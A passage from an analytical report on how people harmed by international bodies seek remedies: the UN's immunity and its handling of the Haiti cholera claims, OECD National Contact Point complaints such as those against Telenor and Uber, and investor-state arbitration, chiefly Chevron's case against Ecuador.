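The plaintiffs first argued that the UN has immunity only if it provides a remedy. Cabranes read the treaty as he would a contract. Section 2 contains one exception, an express waiver, and under a long-standing rule of interpretation, naming one exception excludes others. Courts also expect plain words such as "if" or "provided that" before they make one promise depend on another, and no such words connect sections 2 and 29. The plaintiffs quoted the UN's assurance to the International Court of Justice that its immunity does not leave claimants without a remedy. Cabranes replied that this showed at most that the UN considered section 29 binding. The plaintiffs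 also cited European rulings that made an international organisation's immunity depend on an alternative remedy, but he found that most of them interpreted other treaties.

The second form of the argument relied on another rule of contract law, under which one party's serious breach releases the other from its obligations. The court did not decide whether the UN had committed such a breach. It held that private individuals generally cannot invoke a treaty violation unless a state whose rights were infringed has protested, and no state had. The court rejected a separate argument that immunity denied the American plaintiffs their constitutional right to go to court, because accepting it would also have abolished the immunity of judges and prosecutors.

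Cabranes's reading of the text is strong, because the drafters could easily have made immunity conditional and did not. But the rule on breach has an odd result. Section 29 requires the UN to settle private people's claims, yet only governments can object when it refuses. No court considered whether O'Brien had been right to call the claims political, so the judgments did not vindicate the refusal. The commercial exception that the Supreme Court later applied to the International Finance Corporation does not help the UN's victims, because the UN's immunity rests on its own Convention.

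In a second class action, *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, filed in Brooklyn, the plaintiffs argued instead that the UN had waived its immunity by repeatedly promising to accept liability for damage peacekeepers caused that was not due to operational necessity. Judge Sandra Townes dismissed the case in August 2017, and The New York Times (2017) reported that it was the last remaining class action.

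### The $40 billion figure and the apology

Alston thought officials were more worried about money and precedent than about legal principle. The plaintiffs had asked for $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. Based on the official toll in 2016, this came to almost $40 billion, nearly five times the UN's annual peacekeeping budget. Some officials and diplomats told him they favoured a remedy, but that nothing could happen while the lawsuit continued, for fear of encouraging other lawsuits.

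He answered that the figure was a reason to settle. If the UN offered nothing, a court somewhere might eventually decide that its immunity was indefensible. If it offered a remedy, it could apply the General Assembly's limits, pay a lump sum, and treat families of the dead differently from the far larger number who had recovered. His argument is persuasive, though the limits would protect the UN less if someone proved gross negligence.

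In August 2016 someone leaked a draft of Alston's report to the New York Times, and the UN announced a "new approach". The Deputy Secretary-General confirmed it to Alston in a letter dated 19 August, the day after the appeals court ruled, and promised material assistance to victims and their families. The letter repeated that the UN had a moral responsibility but denied any legal one. The leak shows that bad publicity could change the UN's response, but the UN accepted no obligation that a court could enforce.

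In December 2016 the UN formally apologised for its role in the epidemic and launched a $400 million plan, as *Cholera in the Time of MINUSTAH* recounts. One part would fight cholera through treatment, clean water and sanitation, and the other would help the people the disease had hurt most. But the UN asked governments for voluntary contributions instead of charging the cost to its regular budget. That August, Alston had asked why governments would now give more generously when they had funded only 18 per cent of Haiti's $2.2 billion plan to eliminate cholera and the UN still acknowledged no legal duty.

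### What the UN raised and spent

Governments gave very little. HaitiLibre's *Funding Failure for the $400M UN Funds* quoted Ban's successor, António Guterres, as acknowledging that only 2 per cent of the money had arrived. By the end of 2025 the plan's trust fund had received $21.9 million, about 5.5 per cent of the $400 million target, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Canada and Japan gave roughly another $7 million outside the fund. The American aid agency USAID gave the fund $10 million, Nepal gave $5,237, and Belize, Grenada and Palau gave $79 each. The fund's listed donors do not include China or Russia, both permanent members of the Security Council, which had sent the peacekeepers.

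The UN Development Programme and UNOPS, the UN's project-services agency, ran the community projects with a little over half of the money. Most of the rest paid for cholera treatment and prevention by UNICEF and the Pan American Health Organization. According to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the community projects had reached 43 communities. They repaired water points and latrines, reopened a youth centre in Saint-Marc, and installed a solar-powered mill. A woman quoted in the report said the project had made residents "feel seen" because somebody had finally asked what they needed.

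A latrine or a mill can help everyone in a village, including people who never fell ill, but it does not compensate a woman who lost her husband or a family that went into debt to bury a child. Alston had taken the August promise to mean that the UN would compensate victims. Three years after the launch, Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Violations of the right to effective remedy*, a submission to UN human rights experts, called the new approach "fundamentally inadequate". The experts had received reports that victims had too little say in designing the projects. They traced many of the shortcomings to the UN's refusal to admit legal responsibility, and stressed that asking governments for charity is entirely different from paying a debt, according to Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic complaint prompts UN experts to urge justice for Haiti cholera epidemic*.

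Lack of money and poor records were also reasons to fund projects rather than pay individuals. Split among all 805,000 recorded cases, the fund would have paid about $27 each. Many families had no hospital record of a death, so the UN would have had to decide which claims to accept. These difficulties did not rule out payments to the bereaved, however. Split among the families of the 9,483 people recorded as dead by January 2017, the same money would have come to about $2,300 per death, enough to support one person for about two and a half years at Haiti's national poverty line of $2.42 a day.

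Cholera returned in October 2022, after about three and a half years without a laboratory-confirmed case. By the end of 2024 Haiti had reported another 88,456 suspected cases and 1,351 deaths. In its 2024 report, the fund warned that only $1.36 million remained and appealed for enough money to continue treatment and start projects in up to 15 more communities. No donor contributed in 2025. The fund transferred its last $1.36 million to UN agencies and ended the year with 56 cents.

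### The payment to Belgium

The UN had previously compensated foreigners harmed by its peacekeepers without a court order. After its operation in the Congo in the early 1960s, it agreed with Belgium in 1965 to pay a lump sum for damage to Belgians. Under the terms Alston quotes, the UN accepted financial liability where its agents had violated the laws of war and kept its privileges and immunities. It reached similar agreements with Luxembourg in 1966 and Italy in 1967. These settlements count against the fear that paying the Haitians would have cost the UN its immunity.

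The Belgians had a government willing to press their claims. Haiti's government could have objected to the breach of section 29, and the UN experts approached by the Harvard clinic noted that it had its own options for seeking justice. Yet the appeals court found no state that had protested. Haiti depended on the UN for security and for help against cholera, which may explain its reluctance. Other governments had little reason to intervene. In June 2016, 158 members of the US Congress wrote to the Secretary of State, urging him to press the UN to compensate the victims, while the executive branch was defending the UN's immunity in court. Congress did not withhold money, as it had to get the World Bank to create its Inspection Panel in 1993.

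The Belgian model would have been hard to apply in Haiti. It covered far fewer people and concerned violations of the laws of war, whereas the Haitians alleged negligence. A lump sum also passes through the government that negotiates it, so Haitian officials would have had to decide which families qualified, using the same incomplete records. The claims commission provided for in the UN's agreement with Haiti could have heard each family's evidence without waiting for the government to take up their claims.

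## OECD National Contact Points

People whom companies harm abroad can find it very hard to sue, even though companies do not have the UN's immunity. Since 2000 such people have also been able to complain to a government office called a National Contact Point.

The contact points promote the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct, a set of recommendations from governments to companies. Governments adopted the first version in 1976 and the latest in 2023. The Guidelines cover human rights, employment, the environment, bribery and consumer interests, among other subjects. Their core is due diligence, which means that a company should look for harm connected with its business, prevent or reduce it, and help repair any harm it has caused. The Guidelines don't legally bind companies, but each government that adheres to them must run a contact point. There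 are 52 contact points, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), the annual report on their work in 2025.

Any individual or organisation from any country may complain, free of charge, to a contact point about a company operating "in or from" its territory. A miner in the Democratic Republic of the Congo can complain in Paris about a French company, even though his own government has not adhered to the Guidelines. The complaints that contact points received in 2025 concerned events in 56 countries, 24 of which had not adhered. The rule also covers companies from countries that have not adhered if they operate in one that has. For example, two French members of parliament complained to France's contact point about Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer that sells clothes in France.

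### From complaint to follow-up

The first of the five steps is coordination. If a case involves several adhering countries, their contact points agree on which of them will lead. Among cases closed in 2025 in which the company was based in one adhering country and the harm arose in another, the contact point in the company's home country led two-thirds. The OECD says this is because both sides often want to settle a problem through company-wide policy, which headquarters decides. Having the home country lead can suit a campaign group with staff in Europe better than a factory worker who does not know the language or law of the country handling her case.

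The contact point then makes an initial assessment of whether the complaint deserves further examination. It considers who the complainants are, whether they have substantiated a significant issue, how the company is connected to it, and whether examining it would serve the purposes of the Guidelines. Accepting a case does not mean the company did anything wrong.

The contact point then offers its "good offices", usually mediation. The company may refuse, and the contact point cannot summon the company's directors, demand its files or fine it for refusing.

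Fourth, the contact point closes the case with a public final statement. If the two sides have reached an agreement, the statement records it, although the terms are often confidential. If they have not, most contact points recommend changes for the company to make. Some also issue a determination, which is a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines, but only seven of the 52 contact points have done so in the past three years. A company can reject a determination, just as it can refuse mediation. Shein took part in mediation but did not reach an agreement. In September 2025 the French contact point found that Shein had failed to observe several parts of the Guidelines, and the company disputed the analysis.

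Finally, the contact point is expected to check whether the company has carried out the agreement or the recommendations. If the company has done nothing, the contact point can publish that fact but has no further power under the procedure.

### Complaints and outcomes in 2025

Contact points received far more complaints in 2025 than ever before, but the number they closed hardly changed.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
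|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 56 | 120 |
| Cases closed | 52 | 56 |
| Share of closed cases that contact points had accepted | 58% | 54% |
| Share of accepted cases with mediation | 32% | 40% |
| Share of mediated cases that led to agreement | 57% | 25% |
| Agreements of all kinds | 7 | 7 |
| Average length of a concluded case | 1,067 days | 883 days |

The percentages above account for only three of the seven agreements in 2025. Contact points rejected 26 of the 56 closed cases and accepted 30. Mediation took place in 40 per cent of those 30, or 12 cases, and a quarter of the 12 ended in agreement. The other four agreements must therefore have been reached without mediation, or without any that the contact points recorded. Another OECD figure supports the total of seven. Contact points issued determinations in seven cases, which the OECD gives as 30 per cent of the cases that ended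 without agreement. That implies about 23 such cases, so the other seven of the 30 accepted cases ended in agreement. The previous year's report, the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*, has the same gap. It attributes four of that year's seven agreements to mediation and mentions two that the parties reached outside the contact points' process.

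About one in eight complaints that closed in 2025 ended in agreement. Among the rest, the most common reason for failure was the company's refusal to mediate, which accounted for 39 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent a year earlier. In another 30 per cent, the two sides talked but could not agree. Contact points persuaded more companies to attend mediation than in the previous year, but this did not produce more agreements.

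Individuals filed 71 per cent of the year's complaints, or about 85, compared with about 13 in 2024. Complaints from NGOs and trade unions changed much less. The OECD attributes some of the increase to its members' publicity work. It also reports that contact points want training in handling complaints written by AI and disputes between one worker and an employer. Chatbots have therefore probably made filing easier, including for people whose problems should go to another body.

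Individuals are also the least likely to get past the initial assessment.

| Who complained | Cases closed in 2025 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| NGOs | 14 | 86% |
| Trade unions | 8 | 63% |
| Individuals | 28 | 39% |

The OECD suggests that individuals have difficulty building a viable case and may misunderstand what contact points do. Experienced campaign groups know how to tie a grievance to a chapter of the Guidelines and to a company's own decisions, while a person who has lost a job or a bank account may only describe what happened. Contact points could narrow this gap by helping people rewrite weak complaints before assessing them, but few have the staff to do so for 85 people a year.

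Cases concluded in 2025 took an average of 883 days, about 29 months, against a target of 12 to 14 months. That was six months quicker than in 2024, even though two cases that each lasted more than five and a half years pulled the average up. But contact points received 64 more complaints than they closed in 2025, so the average may well rise again when they handle those complaints.

Follow-up is the weakest step. Sixteen of the cases that contact points concluded in 2024 included a plan to check on the company later. In 2025 the OECD recorded follow-up on recommendations in only six cases. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations, two had carried out none, and in the other two cases the contact point reported each side's claims without drawing a conclusion.

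### OECD Watch's count of remedies

Agreements do not always provide a remedy for the people harmed. The OECD notes that they may provide for compensation, further dialogue or better due diligence. In one Swiss case, an international union federation complained that the private bank Lombard Odier had invested in NagaWorld, a hotel operator accused of dismissing strikers and having some imprisoned. After mediation, the bank and the federation issued a joint commitment on human rights and agreed to bring other investors together to press the hotel's owner. This may eventually help the strikers, but the agreement itself did not give any of them a job or money.

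OECD Watch, a network of more than 100 civil society groups, tries to count the cases that brought a remedy. It includes only complaints from communities and NGOs, so its totals are lower than the OECD's. For 2018 it found just two, according to its *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019). For 2024, its *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* lists three agreements that contact points facilitated and a fourth that the parties reached without them. In *State of Remedy 2025* (2026), OECD Watch says many complaints contributed to remedy or changed business practices, but argues that voluntary standards do not drive companies to behave responsibly and that governments must pass binding laws.

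Neither count shows how many people received anything, or how much, and outsiders usually cannot find out because agreements are often confidential. The Guidelines expect contact points to guide the parties, so contact points could require the settlements they oversee to include repair. However, OECD Watch's *Guiding role of NCP* finds that only two of 51 ensure that agreements address past harm.

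Some results come late and indirectly. In March 2019 three NGOs complained to Britain's contact point that Bonsucro, a London-based body that certifies sugar as sustainable, had readmitted the Thai sugar company Mitr Phol despite allegations of human rights abuses in Cambodia. In January 2022 the contact point found that Bonsucro had readmitted the company without proper checks and had not used its leverage over it. The contact point contacted both sides again in September 2024, and by January 2025 they were talking again on their own. They later reported an agreement on the underlying complaint. The order of events suggests that the follow-up helped. If it did, other complainants may have lost out when the ten follow-ups did not take place in 2025.

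### Telenor's sale of its Myanmar network

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. That summer Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, decided to sell its Myanmar subsidiary to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. Whoever owned the network would control records of its customers' calls and movements, which could help the army find its opponents. In July 2021 the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO), a Dutch organisation, complained to Norway's contact point on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar. SOMO alleged that Telenor had not properly assessed the risks of leaving, consulted the people at risk or disclosed enough about the sale. It also pointed to unresolved allegations of corruption and terrorist financing against M1's owners.

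The complaint could not stop the sale, which went through in March 2022, and no later decision could undo the transfer of customer records.

Mediation produced a memorandum of understanding in which Telenor and SOMO agreed to an independent study of the communications industry in Myanmar. They also agreed to explore a digital security relief mechanism, which would give independent help to people endangered by the data trail they had left. But they disagreed about the mechanism, and a further mediation session was cancelled.

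On 11 December 2025, more than four years after the complaint, the contact point published its final statement. It found that Telenor had not done enough ongoing human rights due diligence and should take an active part in remediation. It recommended that the company keep working towards the relief mechanism, including financial support for people at risk, and planned to check progress a year later.

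The complainants therefore obtained a part in the discussions, the promise of a study and an official finding that they could use elsewhere. They did not obtain the relief mechanism, since a recommendation to keep working on one implies that it was not yet running. The finding still carries some weight because the Norwegian state is Telenor's largest shareholder and its own contact point ruled against the company. The contact point also rejected the idea that a company's responsibility ends when it sells its business, a question on which the International Finance Corporation and its complaints office still disagree.

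### Uber's deactivated drivers

In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers, a federation of drivers' unions, filed a complaint against Uber with the Dutch contact point, because the American company runs its international business from Amsterdam. The federation alleged that Uber had done too little to protect drivers around the world from low earnings, long hours and dangers to their health. It also objected to deactivation, in which Uber ends a driver's work by blocking their account.

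No mediation took place because the two sides could not agree on its terms of reference, which set the scope and conditions of the talks. The contact point examined the complaint and published its findings on 21 May 2025. It found three failures to observe the Guidelines.

The contact point found a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage, and found that Uber had not met its due diligence obligations on pay. Uber's practice for deactivating drivers also fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and access to an effective appeal. The contact point considered these shortcomings especially serious because Uber used algorithms in the decisions and drivers alleged racial bias. It also found that Uber had not sufficiently involved drivers and their representatives in decisions about their working conditions.

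The second finding shows how a contact point can examine an automated decision. The contact point could ask whether Uber explained its decisions, guarded against discrimination and offered a workable appeal, without having to establish that the software was biased or why it had blocked a particular driver. An office without engineers can answer these questions because they concern the company's conduct. But a driver who was wrongly blocked still does not learn whether the system made a mistake in his case.

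The drivers waited four years and received a finding and recommendations, including one on reaching a living wage. The contact point could not order Uber to reinstate anyone or pay lost earnings. It planned to follow up after one year. A union can cite the decision in negotiations, in court or before a legislature, but a driver whose account was blocked in 2021 had probably found other work long before the decision came out.

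### Trade support as a penalty

Governments can withhold support from companies that refuse to engage with contact points. Embassies lobby for national companies abroad, export credit agencies insure and finance foreign sales, and ministers take executives on trade missions. An OECD recommendation encourages governments to consider whether a company has engaged with contact points in good faith when they decide who gets this support. It also advises contact points to tell other government departments about their findings.

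Canada has gone furthest in publicly pressuring companies that ignore complaints. When China Gold International Resources, a Canadian-listed mining company, did not respond to a complaint about its mine in Tibet, Canada's contact point announced in 2015 that this would count against the company if it applied for enhanced diplomatic support or export finance. Such threats put outside pressure on a company without involving a court.

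Few contact points can put a company's trade support at risk. In 2025 only 17 per cent of them, or about nine, told the officials who decide on trade support how companies had behaved in a complaint. Losing that support does not hurt companies that don't need it, which may include many of the largest. The penalty also applies only to refusing to engage, so a company can attend every session, concede nothing and keep its support.

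Tying trade support to the determination itself would be stronger, because a company would then risk losing that support if it left the harm unrepaired. But companies would bring lawyers and contest every finding. A civil servant working alone could hardly meet the standard of fairness such decisions would need, so a government would first have to pay for a better office.

Binding laws may eventually matter more than trade support. The OECD has identified 21 laws and similar measures on due diligence in 11 jurisdictions, and nine contact points report that such rules mention them or give them a task. Regulators or judges who can impose penalties could use a contact point's findings, as the Mundra families used the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman's audit in their US lawsuit.

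### Unequal contact points

The OECD requires contact points to be "functionally equivalent", which means equally effective even if their structures differ. They are far from equally effective, mainly because each government decides how to organise and fund its own.

Twenty of the 52 contact points consist of one official, or a few from the same service, inside a single ministry. Such an office may belong to a department whose main job is to attract investment, so an official who criticises a company may be criticising a colleague's client. Others include several ministries, or give business, unions and civil society seats alongside officials. Four consist of outside experts whom the government appoints. Norway and the Netherlands leave their decisions to independent members, which probably helps explain why they were willing to rule against Telenor and Uber. Business has a place in the structures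 of 43 contact points, unions in 41 and civil society groups in 33.

Staffing varies even more, from a tenth of one post at the smallest contact point to seven at the largest. The network had the equivalent of 93 full-time employees in 2025, and 38 per cent of contact points had one or fewer. Half of all contact points reported staff turnover during the year, and a quarter of all staff were new to the job, so several people may handle a complaint that lasts 29 months.

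Staffing at National Contact Points does not always match the number of complaints they receive. Between 2023 and 2025, Sweden received about 4 per cent of all complaints with less than one full-time post, while Portugal received none with more than three posts. The United States received the largest share, 16 per cent, with two to three posts. More than half of the contact points received two complaints or fewer in three years, which gives their officials little chance to become good at handling them.

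At the end of 2025, three contact points still had no written procedure for handling complaints, 25 years after the system began. OECD Watch argues that most contact points "offer no genuine incentives" for either side to engage, because they neither bring about agreements nor rule on whether a company complied. A company that expects neither outcome can safely ignore a complaint.

The OECD's remedy is peer review, in which officials from other contact points visit, interview companies and campaigners, and publish recommendations. These reviews became compulsory with the 2023 Guidelines, and the first eight under the new rules began in 2025. Governments that received reports in 2024 had fully or partly carried out 90 per cent of the recommendations a year later. Some of the recommendations they struggled with concerned structure and resources, the main causes of the inequality. Peer reviews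 can persuade a ministry to rewrite its procedures or repair its website, but they cannot force a government to fund more staff.

### The guidance on responsible AI

Uber's deactivation system is an example of software that makes decisions about people who have no say in its design. In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which extends the Guidelines' approach to companies that develop and use AI. It builds on the method the OECD set out for all industries in 2018. Under that method, a company should adopt a policy, identify the harm connected with its business, prevent or reduce it, track the results, report on them, and provide for remedy or cooperate in it where appropriate. Like the Guidelines, the guidance is voluntary, and people who want to complain that a company has ignored it still have to go to a contact point.

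Under the remedy step, a company that caused or contributed to the harm should help to repair it. If the harm is only linked to its products through a business partner, the company should use its influence over the partner but need not provide the remedy itself. This distinction is likely to be the main point of dispute in complaints about AI. Uber both ran the system and blocked the drivers, so responsibility was hardly in question. But if a bank buys a general-purpose model, adapts it and uses it to refuse loans unfairly, the developer can argue that it is merely linked to the refusals, and the bank can argue that it could not have seen the flaw. To answer either argument, the applicant would need to know a good deal about how the system was built, and the contact point cannot make the companies disclose that information.

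In the Bonsucro decision, the contact point faulted an organisation for failing to use its influence over a member accused of abuse. In the Telenor decision, the contact point expected a company to help with harm that might result from the buyer's use of a network it had sold. A complainant could argue by analogy that a developer should examine how its customers use a model and act when it learns of harm. No contact point has to accept the analogy, since decisions in one country do not bind the others.

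The OECD's report on 2025 does not name any complaint against a developer of AI models. It lists 13 complaints about the information and communication sector, nearly double the usual share. The OECD says this sector includes social media and AI companies, so one or more of the complaints may concern a developer. Among the cases the report describes, the Uber decision comes closest to a precedent, but Uber is mainly a transport company that uses algorithms.

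Several of the leading developers are American, so many complaints about them would probably go to the US contact point. It has the largest caseload and two to three staff, and it has long declined to rule on whether companies observed the Guidelines. Complainants might do better to ask the contact point in a European country where the developer has operations to take the lead, as the drivers did with Uber in the Netherlands. At the average pace of 2025, a complaint filed on the day the guidance appeared would end in July 2028.

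## Investor-state arbitration

A National Contact Point can find that a multinational company has harmed people abroad, but it cannot make the company pay them. Investment treaties give foreign companies a much stronger procedure against governments they accuse of harming them. The companies can take the government before arbitrators, whose awards courts in most countries will enforce. Of the seven channels, this is the only one that regularly produces binding orders to pay foreigners.

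In an investment treaty, two or more governments promise to treat each other's investors in certain ways. They usually promise to compensate investors for expropriation, including "indirect" expropriation, where a regulation destroys most of an investment's value but leaves the owner in possession. They also promise "fair and equitable treatment", a vaguer standard that can cover an abrupt change in the rules or an unfair trial. According to *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025), a note by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, investors invoked this standard in about 85 per cent of the cases whose legal basis is known, and arbitrators found breaches of it more often than of any other.

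Each government also agrees in advance to arbitrate with any investor from the other country who claims that it broke these promises. The UN never gave Haiti's cholera victims such consent, so its immunity blocked their claims. At the end of 2025 there were 3,369 investment treaties, at least 2,661 of them in force, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). Not all of them allow investors to bring claims, but most of the older ones do. A company can also gain access to a more generous treaty by holding its investment through a subsidiary in a third country.

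The investor and the government normally appoint one arbitrator each, and the two sides, the two arbitrators or an outside body choose a third to preside. The tribunal hears witnesses, can order each side to produce documents, and issues an award. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Others follow rules written by the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague often administers them. An ICSID case usually takes five to ten years, according to *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Perfil.

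Through ICSID, the World Bank Group gives foreign investors access to tribunals that can award damages, but people harmed by the same investment cannot bring claims there. Since 2006, ICSID's rules have allowed outsiders to ask to submit a brief, but the tribunal can refuse, and submitting one does not give them a claim of their own.

### Enforcing an award

Two conventions help investors collect arbitration awards from governments that refuse to pay. The ICSID Convention of 1965 requires every member state to enforce the financial part of an ICSID award as it would a final judgment of its own courts, and national courts cannot review the award. The losing side can ask an ICSID committee to annul it on narrow grounds, but in 2024 committees rejected seven requests and granted one in part. The New York Convention of 1958 covers most other awards. It lets a court refuse enforcement for a few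 reasons, such as an unfair procedure or a conflict with public policy, but not because the arbitrators misjudged the facts.

An investor can therefore look for government property to seize in any country that has joined the relevant convention. Commercial assets can be seized, but embassies and other property that serves a sovereign purpose are generally protected. In 2017 an ICSID tribunal ordered Argentina to pay for expropriating the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas. Argentina did not pay, and in 2026 American courts allowed Titan Consortium, the fund collecting the debt, to seek the seizure of Argentine assets. The debt had grown to $390 million, and in December Argentina's lawyers were still trying to have the ruling reviewed, Perfil reported.

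The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that turned away the fishing families of Mundra, has upheld an order for Venezuela to pay a Barbadian oil investor more than $100 million, according to Law360's *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order*. The outcomes differed because the families needed an exception to the International Finance Corporation's immunity, whereas Congress has told American courts to enforce arbitral awards against foreign states.

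Some governments do not pay the awards against them. City AM's *Governments owe $80bn in investor-state Arbitration losses* gives an estimate by the consultancy Thorndon Partners of more than $80 billion in outstanding debts from these cases. If that includes the $50 billion that tribunals ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, one dispute makes up most of the total. Most governments have more to lose than Russia does from a reputation for ignoring awards, since they need to borrow abroad and attract investors.

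### Known cases, outcomes and sums

Investors had brought 1,463 known treaty cases by the end of 2025, including 56 that year. Some arbitrations stay secret for years, so the figure for 2025 will probably rise. The governments of 137 countries and the European Union have each faced at least one case. About four-fifths of the 2025 cases were against developing countries, and investors from developed countries brought about 70 per cent of them.

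| Outcome of concluded cases, 1987–2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| State won | 38% |
| Investor won money | 29% |
| Settled | 17% |
| Discontinued | 13% |
| Tribunal found a breach but awarded no money | 3% |

Governments win more often than investors, but they can win without a ruling on whether they acted wrongly. On 30 September 2026 a tribunal dismissed a $460 million claim against Honduras by the Mexican company JLL Capital, which accused the country of expropriating its subsidiary and denying it justice. The majority held that the dispute concerned financial services, which the treaty's investment chapter excluded, so the tribunal did not rule on the accusations. Honduras's chief lawyer called it the country's first victory among 13 ICSID cases, according to Infobae's *Honduras evita pagar $460 millones tras fallo favorable en arbitraje internacional* (2026). Settlements make investors'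 success hard to measure because most of their terms are confidential.

Between 2015 and 2024, the average award was $233.9 million and the median was $40 million. The average was higher because of a small number of very large awards. Investors claimed $981.8 million on average, with a median of $162.4 million, and those who won received about a quarter of what they had claimed. These figures exclude a few extreme cases, such as Yukos, as well as interest and legal costs, both of which can be large.

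### Chevron and the villagers of Lago Agrio

In 1964 Ecuador let TexPet, a subsidiary of the American oil company Texaco, drill in its northern Amazon. TexPet later worked in a consortium with the state oil company and left in 1992. Arbitrators who eventually ruled in the company's favour wrote that its drilling had caused "crude oil pollution in the former concession area of the Oriente", Ecuador's Amazon region.

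People from the area sued Texaco in New York in 1993. In 1995, while that case was pending, Texaco agreed with Ecuador's government to clean up part of the damage. In 1998 the government certified that Texaco had done so and released it from further claims. Texaco argued that Ecuador was the proper place for the lawsuit, and the American courts agreed. Forty-eight plaintiffs sued Chevron, which had merged with Texaco, in the Amazonian town of Lago Agrio in 2003. On 14 February 2011 Judge Nicolás Zambrano ordered Chevron to pay $18.2 billion, including $8.6 billion in punitive damages that it could have avoided by apologising. Ecuador's National Court of Justice later removed the punitive part, leaving about $9.5 billion, and the Constitutional Court upheld the judgment in 2018.

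Chevron had meanwhile sued the plaintiffs' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, in New York under an anti-racketeering law. In 2014 Judge Lewis Kaplan found that Donziger and his colleagues had obtained the judgment by fraud, which included promising Zambrano a bribe and writing much of his ruling for him. Kaplan barred them from profiting from the judgment and from trying to enforce it in the United States, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2016. Donziger denies the bribery. His supporters point out that an important witness was a former Ecuadorian judge whom Chevron had paid and moved to the United States. Donziger later lost his law licence and served a sentence for contempt of court.

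Chevron had also begun an arbitration against Ecuador in 2009 under the investment treaty between Ecuador and the United States. A state is responsible in international law for what its judges do, so a corrupt judgment can breach its promises to investors. According to Oil & Gas 360's *Ecuador Found Liable for Violating International Law, Supporting Fraud and Corruption*, the tribunal unanimously held in August 2018 that the plaintiffs' side had obtained the judgment by "fraud, bribery and corruption". Ecuador had appointed one of the arbitrators, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as bias towards investors. The tribunal ordered Ecuador to make the judgment unenforceable and to compensate Chevron for the harm the judgment had done.

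The tribunal took another seven years to fix the amount. Chevron claimed about $890 million, mostly for legal fees. Ecuador put the claim at $3.35 billion, probably because its figure included interest and the further damages Chevron wanted for harm to its reputation. In November 2025 the tribunal awarded about $220 million. IISD's *Chevron to collect over USD 200 million in decade-old arbitration*, an account by a sustainable-development institute critical of investor-state arbitration, explains the reductions. The tribunal refused fees from before the 2011 judgment and deducted what Chevron would have spent on an honest trial. In several countries it allowed fees for only the first two international law firms, although Chevron had hired as many as eight American firms for the Lago Agrio case alone. Chevron sought $323 million for its case against Donziger and received 15 per cent. One arbitrator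 dissented because he thought it deserved the full sum.

In February 2026 the tribunal corrected its arithmetic and reduced the award by $5.7 million, to about $215 million (Teleamazonas, *Tribunal reduce a USD 215 millones la indemnización que Ecuador debe pagar*, 2026). That is close to the average award but more than five times the median. The tribunal still had to decide who would pay for the arbitration. On 17 July Chevron asked a federal court in Washington to enforce the award under the New York Convention, saying Ecuador had paid nothing (*Petition to Recognize Arbitration Award*, 2026). With interest, the debt came to more than $224 million, according to *Oil Companies Seek To Confirm $224M Attorney Fees Award Against Ecuador* (Mealey's, 2026).

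Chevron regards the award as repayment of money it spent resisting a fraud. Its law firm, King & Spalding, adds that Ecuador broke the 1995 settlement. The tribunal found that TexPet had spent about $40 million on remediation and community projects, and saw "no cogent evidence" that it had failed to carry out the government-approved plan, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *International tribunal rules for Chevron in ongoing Ecuador case*. The Ecuadorian columnist Juan Carlos Díaz argues in *Ecuador vs. Chevron* that the real scandal is that plaintiffs could capture the country's courts, and that arbitration is a necessary counterweight.

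The villagers' organisation, UDAPT, says the judgment remains valid because Ecuador's highest court confirmed it and no arbitration panel can overturn it. Amazon Watch, an American group that supports the villagers, puts Ecuador's total bill for the two companies' claims at nearly $400 million, including an earlier award of $112 million and the cost of defending itself. UDAPT objects that the state is paying the company that lost the case when it should be enforcing the judgment, according to Entrepueblos' *Dossier de prensa UDAPT contra Chevron Texaco* (2026).

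The evidence of fraud is strong, since an American judge and a tribunal with an Ecuadorian appointee both found it. But a corrupt judgment does not show that the villagers' water was clean. If their lawyers bribed the judge, that harmed the villagers too, because they lost any chance of collecting for pollution that the tribunal acknowledged. The villagers were not parties to the arbitration, so they could not argue this before the tribunal ordered Ecuador to cancel their judgment. In 2011, while considering whether it had jurisdiction, the tribunal also refused to let an Ecuadorian foundation and IISD file a brief.

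The settlement had already weakened the villagers' position. In 2013 the tribunal held that the government had given up all "public interest or collective environmental claims", including those brought by third parties, when it signed the settlement, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. The government had thus given up claims about the villagers' land in an agreement they had not signed. In a fair trial, each villager might still have been able to bring a claim for their own illness or lost income.

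The villagers have also had much worse prospects of collecting than Chevron. They tried to enforce their judgment in Argentina, Brazil and Canada. They say the courts there refused because Chevron Corporation owns almost nothing in its own name and holds its assets through more than 70 subsidiaries, many in tax havens. The fraud findings would have given courts another reason to refuse. To collect from Ecuador, Chevron only has to find property the state owns.

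### The defence of the system and its critics

The best argument for investment treaties resembles the one for the World Bank's Inspection Panel. A foreign company has no vote in the country where it invests. It cannot move a mine or a power station once it has built one, and a government that needs money or popularity may be tempted to seize it. Local judges may depend on that government, and the company's own government may not want to spoil relations over one investor. Arbitration is a clear improvement on the time before investment treaties, when powerful countries sometimes sent warships to collect what their investors were owed.

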